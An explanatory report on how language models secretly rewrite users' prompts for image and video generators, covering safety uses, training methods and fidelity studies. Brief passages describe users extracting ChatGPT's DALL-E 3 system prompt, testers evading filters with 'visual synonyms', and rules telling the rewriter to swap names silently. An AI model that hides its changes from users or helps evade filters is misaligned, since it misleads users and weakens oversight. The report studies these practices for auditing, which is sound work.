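# Hidden prompt rewriting by language models as a safety and steering layer

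## What a prompt rewriter is and where it sits

A prompt rewriter is a language model that changes a user's request to an AI system before the system acts on it. Rewriters are most common in image and video products. The user types a prompt describing what they want to see. The rewriter turns it into a revised prompt, usually much longer, and passes that to the generator, the model that makes the image or video. The user often sees only the finished result. Providers also call rewriting prompt revision, prompt transformation or prompt enhancement.

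*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how much a revised prompt can differ from the original. In January 2025 the researchers sent the prompt "a family" to DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI launched in October 2023. The revised prompt was about ninety words long and described a family of five on a picnic in a sunny park. An East Asian mother spreads a checked blanket while a Caucasian father unpacks fruit, sandwiches and a jug of lemonade. Their three children, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian preteen boy and a Middle Eastern toddler, play catch nearby, with tall trees and a blue sky behind them.

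Some of those ninety words improve the picture and others implement a company policy about how to depict people, but the text doesn't mark which are which.

### One request, step by step

The request begins as user text. The prompt "A family" is under-specified because it omits details that any picture must include, such as how many people there are and what they look like.

An input filter checks the text and either lets it through or stops it, without changing a word. "A family" passes.

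The rewriter produces the revised prompt from the user's text and a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the operator (the company that runs the service). In ChatGPT, the chat model itself was the rewriter for DALL-E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a public account of the model's risks and safeguards, GPT-4 talked with the user and then wrote the text that went directly to the image model.

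The generator works from the revised prompt. DALL-E 3 drew a picnic because its instructions described a picnic.

An output filter checks the finished picture and can withhold it. If the picture passes, the service sends it to the user, or to a developer's software through an application programming interface (API), sometimes with the revised prompt.

Real systems depart from this order. Microsoft sold access to DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud, and its documentation page *Prompt transformation* puts revision before content filtering, which checks the prompt and, where applicable, the output. A filter placed before the rewriter logs what users ask for, while one placed after it can log what the generator is about to receive. If the operator filters only after rewriting, and the rewriter softens a forbidden request, the logs may not show that anyone made it.

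Error messages don't show whether a model rewrote the prompt. When OpenAI's current image API blocks a request, the error can include a field that gives the stage of the block as "input", "output" or, rarely, "unknown". None of these values is specific to rewriting, because a successful rewrite raises no error.

### Rewriting, refusing, blocking and the system prompt

Suppose a user asks for a picture of Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, wearing a floral shirt and playing a ukulele. The chat model can refuse to write an image prompt. A filter can block the request because the name is on a list, or block the picture because the face is recognizable. In each case the user gets no picture and can tell that something stopped it. A rewriter instead changes the prompt. OpenAI's published revision of this request opens with "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii" and keeps the shirt and the ukulele.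 The user gets a picture, and may assume the face is wrong because the image generator made a mistake.

*Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, an article in The Decoder, called this "essentially a stealth moderation system". The description is fair for the removal of names but fits the checked blanket and the lemonade less well. The article also assumed that ChatGPT rewrites violations that look unintentional and blocks blatant ones. That would be a sensible design, but OpenAI's system card doesn't describe any test of the user's intent.

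OpenAI's own test on public figures shows several of these responses working together. The company ran the launch version on 500 early-trial prompts that it had found likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which includes the output filter, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a picture of a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% or so produced pictures without one. OpenAI does not break that last group down, so outsiders can't tell how many of those pictures would have shown a public figure without the rewriter.

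The system prompt contains the operator's general instructions to the rewriter, while the revised prompt is the text the rewriter produces for one request. Microsoft's wording can blur the difference. Its page says the process "applies a safety and quality system message to your original prompt", but the service returned a new text about the user's particular picture. An auditor wants both prompts, because the system prompt is evidence of what the operator intended and the revised prompt is evidence of what the rewriter did.

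One revised prompt is weak evidence of how a rewriter usually behaves, however. Microsoft warns that the process is non-deterministic, so the same request can produce different revisions. In a sample from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a guide to the rewriter for Google's Imagen image models, a single request for two paintings of a raccoon in formal clothes returned two revised prompts, one with a tuxedo and one with a black jacket. The "a family" pair likewise shows that DALL-E 3 could produce such a text, but not how often it did.

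### Why operators rewrite

Relatively vague requests make poor pictures, so OpenAI tuned the link between GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 to add detail before a request reaches the generator. The added detail suits a model that learned from captioned images. In Microsoft's example, the user asked for a "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" and the rewriter added a sunset, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and the snow on Mount Rainier. Google warns that switching its rewriter off may reduce both the picture's quality and its resemblance to the user's prompt. Its position is therefore that rewriting a prompt can make the picture match the original wording better. That is plausible for a user who had no particular skyline in mind, but doubtful for one who wanted Seattle under cloud. Google's guide gives no measurements that would support or contradict the claim.

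The second reason is bias. A generator cannot easily draw a person of no apparent age, sex or skin color, so when the prompt doesn't specify them, they follow patterns in the training data. OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 tended by default to draw people who looked White, female and young. Other words in the prompt can also shift these defaults. In one test prompt, a woman plays the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the prompt described the man as Asian, the violinist tended to look Asian too, although the prompt gave no ethnicity for her. Describing him as African had no such effect. OpenAI addressed the bias with what it calls grounding, in which the rewriter adds specific attributes when the prompt lacks them. Grounding is demographic insertion when it adds attributes such as gender or ethnicity.

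A rewriter can also remove the part of a request that breaks the operator's rules and let the rest go ahead. A request for LeBron James as a jockey became "a professional basketball player as a jockey". In place of Nelson Mandela's name, the rewriter put "a well-respected elderly black politician", which still points toward him.

OpenAI did not say which reason explains each addition to "a family", so the sorting below is based on the purposes it has stated.

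| Added to "a family" | Purpose it fits |
|---|---|
| Sunny park, trees, lawns, blue sky | Picture quality |
| Picnic, blanket, food, game of catch | Picture quality |
| A sense of joy and togetherness | Picture quality |
| An ethnicity for each of the five people | Policy on depicting people |
| Mother and father, girl and boy | Partly policy, since OpenAI's grounding covers gender as well as race |
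| Five people, and the children's ages | Unclear: a picture must show some number of people of some age |

A rewriter that is only filling in a scene can still make a demographic choice, whether or not any policy asked for one. In March 2026, Urman and colleagues gave Imagen 4 the prompt "a couple", and the rewriter expanded it into a description of a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, with details of hair, shirt and sundress. The rewrite didn't state an ethnicity, but it specified the sex of both people.

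A word added to a prompt can also change parts of the image that it doesn't describe. OpenAI shows two pictures of an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park, generated from prompts that differ only in the word "Japanese". The man's apparent ethnicity changed, and so did the blurred scenery behind him. An operator who adds an ethnicity for policy reasons may therefore also change the setting.

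### The five measures around DALL-E 3

OpenAI never meant the rewriter to work alone. Before release it filtered the most explicit material out of the training data, and around the finished model it placed five further measures:

- ChatGPT refusals: the chat model declines to write image prompts on some sensitive topics.
- Prompt input classifiers: automated checks, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, look for messages that may violate the usage policy, and a violating prompt ends in a refusal.
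- Blocklists: OpenAI maintains lists of text in various categories, drawn from its work on DALL-E 2, its own search for risks and the experience of early users.
- Prompt transformations: ChatGPT rewrites the submitted text.
- Image output classifiers: models examine the generated picture and may block it before the user sees it.

In this report's terms, the input classifiers and blocklists are input filters, the image classifiers are output filters, and the rewriter performs the "prompt transformations". OpenAI used these transformations to prompt DALL-E 3 more effectively. It also used them to make prompts comply with its guidelines, by removing the names of public figures, "grounding people with specific attributes" and describing branded objects in generic terms. At launch, OpenAI controlled this behavior by tuning the system prompt.

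Using several layers helps because each one can fail. OpenAI's testers found that they could ask for "red liquid" instead of "blood", a trick the company calls a visual synonym, and an input filter that looks for forbidden words would probably miss it. Removing names can also fail, because the image generator can still connect the rewritten description with a famous face. An early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes drew public figures without an explicit request for them, and OpenAI includes the LeBron James and Mandela prompts among its examples. The company added an output classifier to detect and remove such pictures.

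### Which products rewrite prompts now

DALL-E 3 is the best-documented case, but Microsoft retired it on Azure on March 4, 2026, and existing deployments there no longer work. Before then, Azure customers could not disable or customize the rewriting.

OpenAI has kept this practice for its newer GPT Image models. According to its current documentation for the image generation tool, a "mainline" model, one of OpenAI's general-purpose language models, automatically revises the user's prompt to improve performance. In the documentation's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The revised prompt adds only that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is warm, and it makes clear that the otter is wearing the scarf. Developers have some control over this step because they choose the mainline model. Urman and colleagues chose a small one,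 gpt-5.4-nano, when they tested GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

Google's Imagen 4 models had a rewriter that was on by default and that developers could switch off. *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* lists every Imagen model as deprecated, with shutdown to begin as early as August 17, 2026. The replacements are called Nano Banana, which *Nano Banana image generation* defines as the native image generation of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model family. When one model both holds the conversation and makes the picture, an auditor cannot assume either way whether a separate rewriter exists. For two of the old Imagen models, the migration guide gives a "thinking level" to use with the replacement, and OpenAI's newest image models have a "complexity" setting for how much the model plans before it renders. Some of the work that rewriters do in text may be moving inside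 the generator, where there may be no revised prompt to inspect.

Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a rewriter that adds description, camera motions, transcription and sound effects to video prompts. It is on by default for Veo 2, but developers can turn it off. Google Cloud has since deprecated some video generation endpoints and advised customers to move off them before June 30, 2026, so the Veo 2 endpoint may no longer run. Urman and colleagues report that xAI also rewrites image prompts, though it stopped returning the revised text around March 2026.

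### Four questions for an operator or auditor

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that automatic rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning, carry biases of its own and go against what a particular user prefers. Anyone who designs, runs or audits a rewriter has to answer for those risks, and for whether the safety benefit is real:

1. Is the meaning kept? Somebody who typed "a family" may have pictured a kitchen table, and needs to get something they would still recognize as their request.
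2. Who is depicted? If the user did not choose the people's gender and ethnicity, either the rewriter or the generator did, and the operator should be able to explain the choice.
3. Is harm prevented? A harmless revised prompt is weak evidence if the generator can still produce the forbidden picture from it.
4. Does the user know? Without the revised prompt, a user cannot tell the operator's policy from the generator's mistake.

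## Building the rewriter

OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on long, machine-written captions, but users tend to type short prompts. This mismatch made a rewriter close to necessary. A language model can expand a short prompt into something like a training caption.

### Long captions and short prompts

Image generators learn from pictures paired with text. For pictures from the web, that text usually comes from the page's author, and much of it describes the picture poorly. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the paper behind DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues show a picture of a white bathtub whose original text advertised a plumbing website. Even accurate captions tend to leave out the background, the position of objects and any writing in the picture. The researchers suspected these flaws were why generators often ignored parts of a prompt.

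To fix this, the researchers built a captioner to write new captions for the whole dataset. The captioner is a language model that predicts each word from the previous words and a numerical summary of the image. Training maximizes the sum of log P(next word | previous words, F(i)) over the caption, where F(i) is the summary of image i. They then fine-tuned the captioner by training it further on a small set of examples. One version wrote short captions about the main subject, such as "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". Another wrote long captions that also covered surroundings, style and color. Its caption for the bathtub is about 75 words long and mentions three pendant lights, a potted plant and a "serene and relaxing ambiance". The revised prompt for "a family", which describes joy and togetherness, is written in much the same style.

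To test the captions, the team trained otherwise identical image generators on different mixtures of original and machine-written captions. Those trained on 95% machine-written captions produced images that matched the test captions better than those from a generator trained only on the originals. Among mixtures with 80%, 90% and 95% long captions, the 95% mixture did best. OpenAI used 95% machine-written captions for DALL-E 3. The other 5% were original captions, included so that the generator could still handle text written the way people write.

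But a generator works poorly on text unlike its training data. Betker and colleagues concluded that their models would work best only with highly descriptive captions. They used GPT-4 to write these from short prompts, a step they call "upsampling". Their instructions asked for 15 to 80 words and included worked examples. In one, "a man holding a sword" becomes a pale figure with long white hair in a dark forest, holding a blade that glows blue. An example like this teaches GPT-4 to add a person's skin and hair color as well as scenery.

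Betker and colleagues measured the effect of expanding prompts on Drawbench, a set of prompts that image generators often get wrong. GPT-4 with vision judged whether each picture matched the original prompt. DALL-E 3's pictures matched 70.4% of the time with the short prompts and 81.0% with the expanded ones. Expansion raised the score of DALL-E 2 by 3.4 points and that of Stable Diffusion XL, a rival generator, by 4.2. The larger gain for DALL-E 3 fits the explanation about captions, although DALL-E 3 differed from the other two models in many other ways.

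However, the judge's instructions were to ignore any objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned, so invented scenery didn't lower the score. The 81.0% is evidence that the requested things appeared, but weak evidence about whether a user would have wanted the rest.

Expanding a prompt also can't correct for the captioner's errors. The captioner was unreliable about where objects stood, so DALL-E 3 often fails to follow phrases like "to the left of" when a rewriter adds them to a prompt.

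### Instructions in a system prompt

The simplest way to build a rewriter is to write instructions for a language model that is already running. ChatGPT worked this way when it first offered DALL-E 3, as the software developer Simon Willison showed in *Now add a walrus* (2023). He asked for a posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco Grand Prix, and ChatGPT wrote four prompts, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolor and a vector image. It passed prompts to DALL-E 3 in a structured message with separate fields for the prompts, the image size and the seed, a number that sets the generator's random starting point. When he typed "Add a walrus", ChatGPT was able to add one to each description because it had access to the earlier conversation.

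Users soon found that ChatGPT would print its instructions on request. The full text appears in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI had not confirmed it, but it is probably genuine. The Decoder got the same text from different accounts, and Willison extracted it himself and knew of no leaked system prompt that had turned out to be false. His four image styles also match one of the rules. The rules fall into six types:

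| Type of rule | What ChatGPT had to do |
|---|---|
| Format | Translate the request into English, write four captions by default and never more, and begin each with the type of image |
| Picture quality | Describe every part of the picture in concrete detail, in more than three sentences |
| Depicting people | State each person's descent and gender, vary them within an occupation, and keep the number of people |
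| Real people | Decline to depict public figures and suggest other ideas, or replace names and revealing titles with generic descriptions |
| Artists' styles | If the artist worked within the last 100 years, replace the name with three adjectives, a movement or era, and a medium |
| Disclosure | Replace names silently, and don't list or discuss the captions in the conversation |

Some of these rules conflict. ChatGPT had to summarize its prompts for the user in plain text, but never refer to them before or after making the images. When a user asked for a public figure, one rule required it to suggest something else, and another required it to swap the name without saying so, even if the user had asked for the prompt to stay unchanged. This second conflict may partly explain why OpenAI's test on public figures produced both refusals and pictures of other people. An operator who writes such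 a list should state which rule takes priority.

The rule on names was also hard to enforce fully. It allowed the text replacing a name to reveal only the person's gender and physique, but OpenAI's rewrite of the Nelson Mandela prompt also revealed his age, race and reputation.

### Adding a second rewriter

An operator can also pass the first model's prompt to a second one, whose only job is to correct it. The second model can be a large general one or a smaller one that the operator has fine-tuned for the task. Before launch, OpenAI compared both options, with and without changes to the system prompt:

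| System prompt | No second rewriter | GPT-4 as second rewriter | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 as second rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several sub-tasks that represent OpenAI's ideal behavior. They appear in the system card's discussion of bias, where OpenAI checked whether the rewriter added gender and race to the prompts that needed them, and how varied the additions were. The scores are therefore best read as measuring compliance with a policy on depicting people, not image quality.

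OpenAI warns that the scores are meaningful only in relation to each other. A score of 64.0 does not mean the rewriter handled 64% of users' prompts correctly, and it isn't comparable with another company's figure. OpenAI doesn't list the sub-tasks or say how many test prompts it used, so small differences may be noise.

Tuning the system prompt alone added 3.2 points. Adding GPT-4 as a second rewriter gained more than three times as much, 10.8 points with the untuned system prompt and 11.3 with the tuned one. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, did about as well as GPT-4 once OpenAI had fine-tuned it, so an operator may not need the largest model available for a narrow job like this.

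OpenAI launched the version that scored 64.0, lower than every option except doing nothing. It cited latency, complexity and the user's experience, because a second rewriter makes the user wait for another model before the generator can start. That may have been a reasonable choice for a chat product, but OpenAI did not publish the length of the delay, so outsiders can't weigh it against the 13.1 points it gave up. Auditors can't assume that a company runs the best rewriter it has tested.

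### Training on the finished pictures

Fine-tuning teaches a rewriter to imitate good examples without testing whether its prompts lead to better pictures. Reinforcement learning adds that test. The rewriter proposes several revised prompts, the generator draws each one, and a scoring model rates the results. Training then makes the rewriter more likely to write prompts like the higher-scoring ones. The generator usually stays unchanged.

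Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RePrompt*, trained a small rewriter this way, starting from Qwen2.5 3B, an open language model with three billion parameters. They wrote 9,000 simple prompts about everyday objects and used 8,000 of them for ordinary fine-tuning. The other 1,000 went into reinforcement learning, which repeated these steps:

1. For one user prompt, the rewriter writes four candidates, each with a passage of reasoning followed by a revised prompt.
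2. FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, draws a picture from each revised prompt.
3. Each candidate gets a reward, R = R_vis + R_struc + R_len.
4. The training program compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ, using A = (r − μ) / σ. It makes candidates with a positive A more likely and the others less likely, while a penalty keeps the rewriter from drifting too far from where it started.

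R_vis scores the image. Half of it comes from ImageReward, a model that predicts which images people prefer, and half from GPT-4V, a vision-language model that checks the image for quality and for agreement with the user's prompt. R_struc is +1 if the output has the right format and −1 otherwise. R_len is +1 if the revised prompt has between 15 and 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and −1 otherwise, because many generators can't read longer prompts. The researchers put the parts on a common scale before adding them. Training took about six hours on eight GPUs.

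They tested the rewriter on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts such as "a photo of a couch below a vase". The scores below run from 0 to 1, all with FLUX as the generator:

| Rewriter | Overall | Position of objects | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4, no special training | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, no special training | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuning only | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
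| Qwen2.5 3B, reinforcement learning only | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, both | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The trained small model beat GPT-4, and most of the gain came from placing objects correctly. Without special training, both language models made the generator worse at counting. The trained rewriter also raised the overall score of another generator, Stable Diffusion 3, from 0.69 to 0.75. These results probably overstate the method's benefit, though, because Wu and colleagues modeled their training prompts on GenEval's. The FLUX score on the complex prompts of a different benchmark, T2I-CompBench, rose only from 0.362 to 0.372.

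A single score for the whole picture also gives the rewriter little information about what went wrong. In *PromptEnhancer*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent instead trained a model to score pictures on 24 separate points. One is negation, as in a prompt for a bowl of beef noodles without scallions. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned their rewriter on 485,119 examples. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the candidate prompts, and professional annotators chose among them by looking at the resulting images.

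Those examples also reflect a policy on what to keep from the user's prompt. Tencent instructed Gemini to keep any famous character the user named, while OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to remove the names of real people and describe branded objects generically. An operator who adopts somebody else's rewriter for its picture quality also adopts its policy.

More recent work suggests that training matters even more when the rewriter is small. *APE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriters on four newer generators. On one of these, FLUX.2-klein-4B, short prompts scored 0.749 without a rewriter and 0.482 after an untrained four-billion-parameter model had rewritten them. Training raised the score to 0.804, close to the 0.826 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model. In *APE*, a router first picks which aspects of the prompt need work, such as lighting or background. Separate rewriters then expand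 each aspect, and a composer joins the pieces into one prompt.

In one example from the paper, the user asked for a father and son asleep on a sofa in the same plaid pajamas. The untrained model left out the pajamas and described the father as "middle-aged" and "Caucasian". The trained rewriter kept the pajamas and didn't add an ethnicity, though in another example it dropped an old swordsman's white hair.

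Huang and colleagues also found that rewriting helps much less when the prompt is already long. Gemini's rewrites improved the scores of all four generators on short prompts and lowered all four on long ones. This fits the caption explanation, because a long prompt already resembles a training caption, so the rewriter can add little and can easily lose details. An operator could leave long prompts unchanged. The router in *APE* can already do this for clear image-editing instructions.

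Developers can also train the rewriter and the generator together. *PromptRL* (2026) reports that generators trained by reinforcement learning can overfit to particular wordings and do far worse when the same request is phrased differently. Including the rewriter in training brought the GenEval score to 0.97. Joint training may make the two models depend on each other, so an operator who replaces one should test the pair again.

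None of these rewards covers public figures or a policy on diversity. A rewriter learns to add whatever the scoring model rates highly, so an operator who wants it to enforce rules has to put them into the reward or check compliance separately. Safety training uses the same method with a reward for harmless output.

### When the developer chooses the rewriter

Developers using OpenAI's image generation tool specify both the rewriter and the generator in each request. For example, they can choose GPT-6 Astra to hold the conversation and revise the prompt, and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst to draw the image. They can also send a prompt straight to the image model. Similarly, xAI's language model normally writes the image prompt, but developers who already have the exact prompt can call the image generator directly.

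As a result, two applications with the same image generator may rewrite prompts differently. A developer who upgrades the conversational model for an unrelated reason also replaces the rewriter, perhaps without noticing. An audit of "GPT Image" covers only one pair of conversational model and image generator, and should record the name and version of both.

The language of the revised prompt can depend on the setup. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 rewrote every request in English. When Urman and colleagues tested GPT-Image-1.5, 52.6% of the revised prompts were in other languages. The share ranged from none to all, depending on the language, country and topic of the request. They tried only one small revision model, so a larger one might translate more consistently. It would be unsafe to place an English-only filter after the rewriter until a developer has checked the rewriter's output language.

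## Checking that the rewritten prompt keeps the user's meaning

Training can raise a rewriter's benchmark scores without bringing the resulting images closer to what users had in mind. To measure how well the images match users' intent, an auditor first has to separate the rewriter's unavoidable changes from its mistakes.

### Filling gaps, contradicting and adding

Some changes specify a detail that any picture has to settle, such as the number of people in "a family". Others contradict the original prompt. Dropping a detail the user stated has much the same effect, because the generator never receives it. A rewriter can also add things that the picture doesn't need and the user didn't ask for, such as the lemonade at the family's picnic.

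In early versions of DALL-E 3, prompt rewriting added details that users hadn't requested, a problem OpenAI called "over-grounding". OpenAI illustrates it with two prompts about tiny potato kings. In one, the kings sit on thrones above a land of potato farms and villages. In the other, a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles stand among the potato citizens. The rewriter seems to have applied a policy on depicting people to a scene without people.

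Even a one-word addition can matter. In OpenAI's example of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, adding "Japanese" to the prompt changed both the man and the park. Comparing the prompts alone would reveal only the new word, so an auditor also needs to compare the images.

A single rewrite can also mix good and bad changes. Wan, Zhou and colleagues give an example in *MAESTRO* (2025), which describes a system that improves a prompt over several rounds. The user asked for a studio close-up of an antique book whose cover carried the words "knowledge is power" in gold, lettered in a flowing, brushed calligraphy with thick strokes. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote the prompt:

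- It made the binding leather, which fills a gap.
- It added a mahogany table, dust in the light and a dark oak bookshelf. The bookshelf fits poorly with a studio shot.
- It described the book as lying open, although the user wanted to see the cover.
- It left out the word "brushed".

The new picture was still better, because the phrase now appeared correctly on the cover and the book looked older. But the lettering wasn't the brushed calligraphy the user had asked for.

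Whether an addition does harm depends on how specific the user's idea was. An added bookshelf may suit someone who just wants an atmospheric old book, but someone making a catalog will have to remove it.

### An experiment with a target picture

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested rewriting on people with a definite goal. Each participant saw a target image and tried to reproduce it with an image generator. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and ran the experiment online in December 2023. They recruited 2,059 people in the US and analyzed results from 1,893, after excluding those who made fewer than ten attempts, kept repeating a prompt or didn't finish the survey.

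There were 15 target images, drawn from business and marketing, graphic design and architectural photography. Participants had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the generator had no memory of earlier ones. Everyone earned $4, and the top 20% earned another $8. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three arms:

| Arm | What happened to the prompt | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
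|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | It went to the generator unchanged | (baseline) |
| DALL-E 3, "verbatim" | A hidden instruction told GPT-4 not to change it | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3, "revised" | GPT-4 rewrote it as usual | 0.0069 |

Participants didn't know which arm they were in, or that a model might rewrite their prompts.

The researchers measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network trained on pictures and their descriptions. CLIP converts a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and pictures with similar content or appearance get similar embeddings. The score is the cosine similarity between the embedding a of a participant's picture and the embedding b of a target picture, (a · b) / (|a| |b|). It is close to 1 when the pictures are very alike and close to 0 when they have little in common. Because one prompt can produce many pictures, the researchers generated ten from each prompt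 and averaged their scores.

DALL-E 3 beat DALL-E 2 both with and without prompt rewriting, but rewriting cut its advantage from 0.0164 to 0.0069, a loss of 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The remaining advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042), so its direction is more certain than its size.

The effect on any one picture was small. The full advantage of 0.0164 is about 0.19 standard deviations of the scores, so the loss is about 0.11 standard deviations.

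When the researchers read the revised prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn by trial and error, because a user who changes one word can't tell whether the new picture reflects that change or the rewriter's. Participants in the verbatim arm wrote prompts 24% longer than those in the DALL-E 2 arm, and the difference grew with practice. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, similarity rose by 0.0084, about half of the verbatim arm's full gain over the DALL-E 2 arm. The other half came from how people wrote for the newer model. The researchers didn't rerun the prompts from the revised arm, so the experiment can't separate the direct harm to each prompt from any harm to learning.

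The result has three limits. Copying a picture is close to the worst case for a rewriter, because the target fixes every detail, so anything the rewriter invents is probably wrong. Most people who ask for a picture of a living room don't have a specific picture to match. The rewriter was also the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

The third limit is that the verbatim arm also included rewritten prompts. Developers couldn't switch the rewriter off, and GPT-4 changed 59% of the prompts it was told to leave alone. The similarity between original and revised prompts, measured by a token sort ratio that ignores word order and gives 100 for an exact match, averaged 77 in the verbatim arm and 44 in the revised arm. The experiment therefore compared light rewriting with heavy rewriting, and a comparison with no rewriting might have shown a larger loss.

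### Evidence that rewriting helps

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a family of open image models, argues that a rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer". That means working out what the user wants when a prompt is unclear and leaving a clear prompt essentially unchanged.

Some requests need rewriting because they don't state exactly what to draw. For "the animal that lays eggs and produces milk", the system has to work out which animal is meant, and a language model is better at this than an image generator. Similarly, a user who asks for "a title" in a picture hasn't said what the title is, so the rewriter chooses the words and where they go. In the developers' blind comparisons, in which people voted between two unlabeled pictures, rewriting helped most with text inside pictures.

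It is hard to say where translating a prompt ends and adding to it begins. The developers' showcase begins with the prompt "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster", which the rewriter expanded to specify a dark navy chalkboard with three sections, drawings of a book, a shopping cart and a rocket, and a footer. Most of these details fill gaps in the prompt, since a poster needs a background and some content, but a teacher who had imagined a plain white poster would have to undo nearly all of them.

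Two other groups measured similar effects. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) used a 32-billion-parameter rewriter with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and separated prompts that require reasoning from prompts that only need more detail. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared how small rewriters handled dense, demanding prompts before and after training. The table also includes results from Wan and colleagues, who tested a simple Gemini rewrite on prompts that Google's Imagen 3 had failed to draw perfectly in eight tries.

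| Study | Test | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boogu-Image-0.1*, Base model | Qwen-Image-Bench, English | 51.00 | 53.73 |
| Same, Turbo model | LongText-Bench (text in pictures) | 0.961 | 0.971 |
| Same, Turbo model | GenEval (short prompts) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Same, Turbo model | DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 88.35 | 87.23 |
| Wan and colleagues | Hard prompts from PartiPrompts | 0.826 | 0.855 |
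| Same | Hard prompts from DSG-1K | 0.772 | 0.815 |
| Abdulrahman and colleagues | Reasoning prompts, % of requirements met | 37.7 | 50.8 |
| Same | Prompts needing only detail, % met | 69.3 | 72.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, untrained Llama 3.1 8B | FaithT2I, Gemini as judge | 62.12 | 55.00 |
| Same, after training | FaithT2I, Gemini as judge | 62.12 | 63.27 |

Scores from different tests aren't comparable, but the pattern within each study is informative. Rewriting added 13.1 points when the original prompt required the generator to reason, but only 2.8 when the prompt just lacked detail. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from reasoning rather than added detail.

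An unchanged average can also hide large changes. On GenEval, Boogu's rewriter left the Turbo model's overall score at 0.84. The score for colors rose from 0.76 to 0.83, but the score for placing objects correctly fell from 0.86 to 0.70, which would leave a user who cares about layout worse off.

The lower score on DPG-Bench is a problem for the developers' claim that a well-designed rewriter can only help. The prompts in that test are already detailed, so a pure translator should leave them unchanged. The drop is only about one point and may be noise, but Huang and colleagues also found that rewriting long prompts lowered scores. Leaving clear prompts unchanged is a good rule for operators, and it needs testing.

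An audit's conclusion can also depend on the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues had three vision-language models score the same test. Rewriting the prompts with an untrained Qwen3 8B model lowered the score by 2.4 points with Gemini as the judge, but raised it by 1.1 with GPT-4o and by 6.4 with Qwen3-VL.

These results don't overturn the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, because the benchmarks check whether a picture meets the requirements in a prompt, without involving users who have a particular picture in mind. Both sets of results can be true if rewriting helps people who leave the generator something to work out and hurts those who already know what they want. None of the newer studies repeated the copying task with a current rewriter, so they don't show how much of the 58% loss would remain today.

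Rewriters may also be able to add less detail without losing quality. Wu, Sun and Ma (2026), in *Prune to Expand*, took the long captions that developers use to train rewriters and removed sentences only weakly related to the user's short prompt. They then scored the trained rewriters using a model that predicts which pictures people prefer. Training on the full captions gave a score of 27.10, compared with 27.33 when up to 40% of a caption could be cut and 26.98 when up to 60% could be. The differences are small, but they suggest that a good part of the detail rewriters usually add is unnecessary. The same paper reports that rewriting raised a GenEval score from 43 to 74. That result deserves less weight because the score without rewriting is strangely low. Boogu's developers list an older model from the same Qwen-Image family at 87 on the same scale.

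### When the rewriter corrects the user

Wan and colleagues noticed that the language model may treat a fantastical scene as illogical and "fix" it, replacing the user's idea with a more ordinary one. The risk grows when a system rewrites a prompt several times, because each version builds on the last.

Their safeguard uses a language model to turn the original prompt into yes-or-no questions before any rewriting. For the antique book, these include "Is there a book?" and "Is the 'knowledge is power' text painted in gold?" After each rewrite, a model checks the revised prompt against every question. If an answer is no, it changes only the part that caused the failure and checks again, by default up to three times. The same questions can be used to check the picture. In one example, the user wanted square red apples on a tree with circular leaves. The check showed that the current picture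 had round apples and ordinary leaves, and the system then revised the prompt to specify apples "carved into cuboid shapes".

This method depends on good questions. For the book, the model also produced "Is the background uncluttered and consistent with a studio setting?" The user had mentioned a studio but not an uncluttered background. This guess is reasonable, but a bad one would force the rewriter to preserve something the user never wanted.

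Liu and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, in which the rewritten prompt describes something that violates physics. In their example, the prompt is "a glass of water turned upside down", and an ordinary rewriter describes the water as hanging in mid-air. Their system generates an image from the rewritten prompt, has a vision-language model find the fault, and then writes a correction. It keeps the correction as training material only if a second image no longer has the fault, still shows everything the user asked for, and has no new faults.

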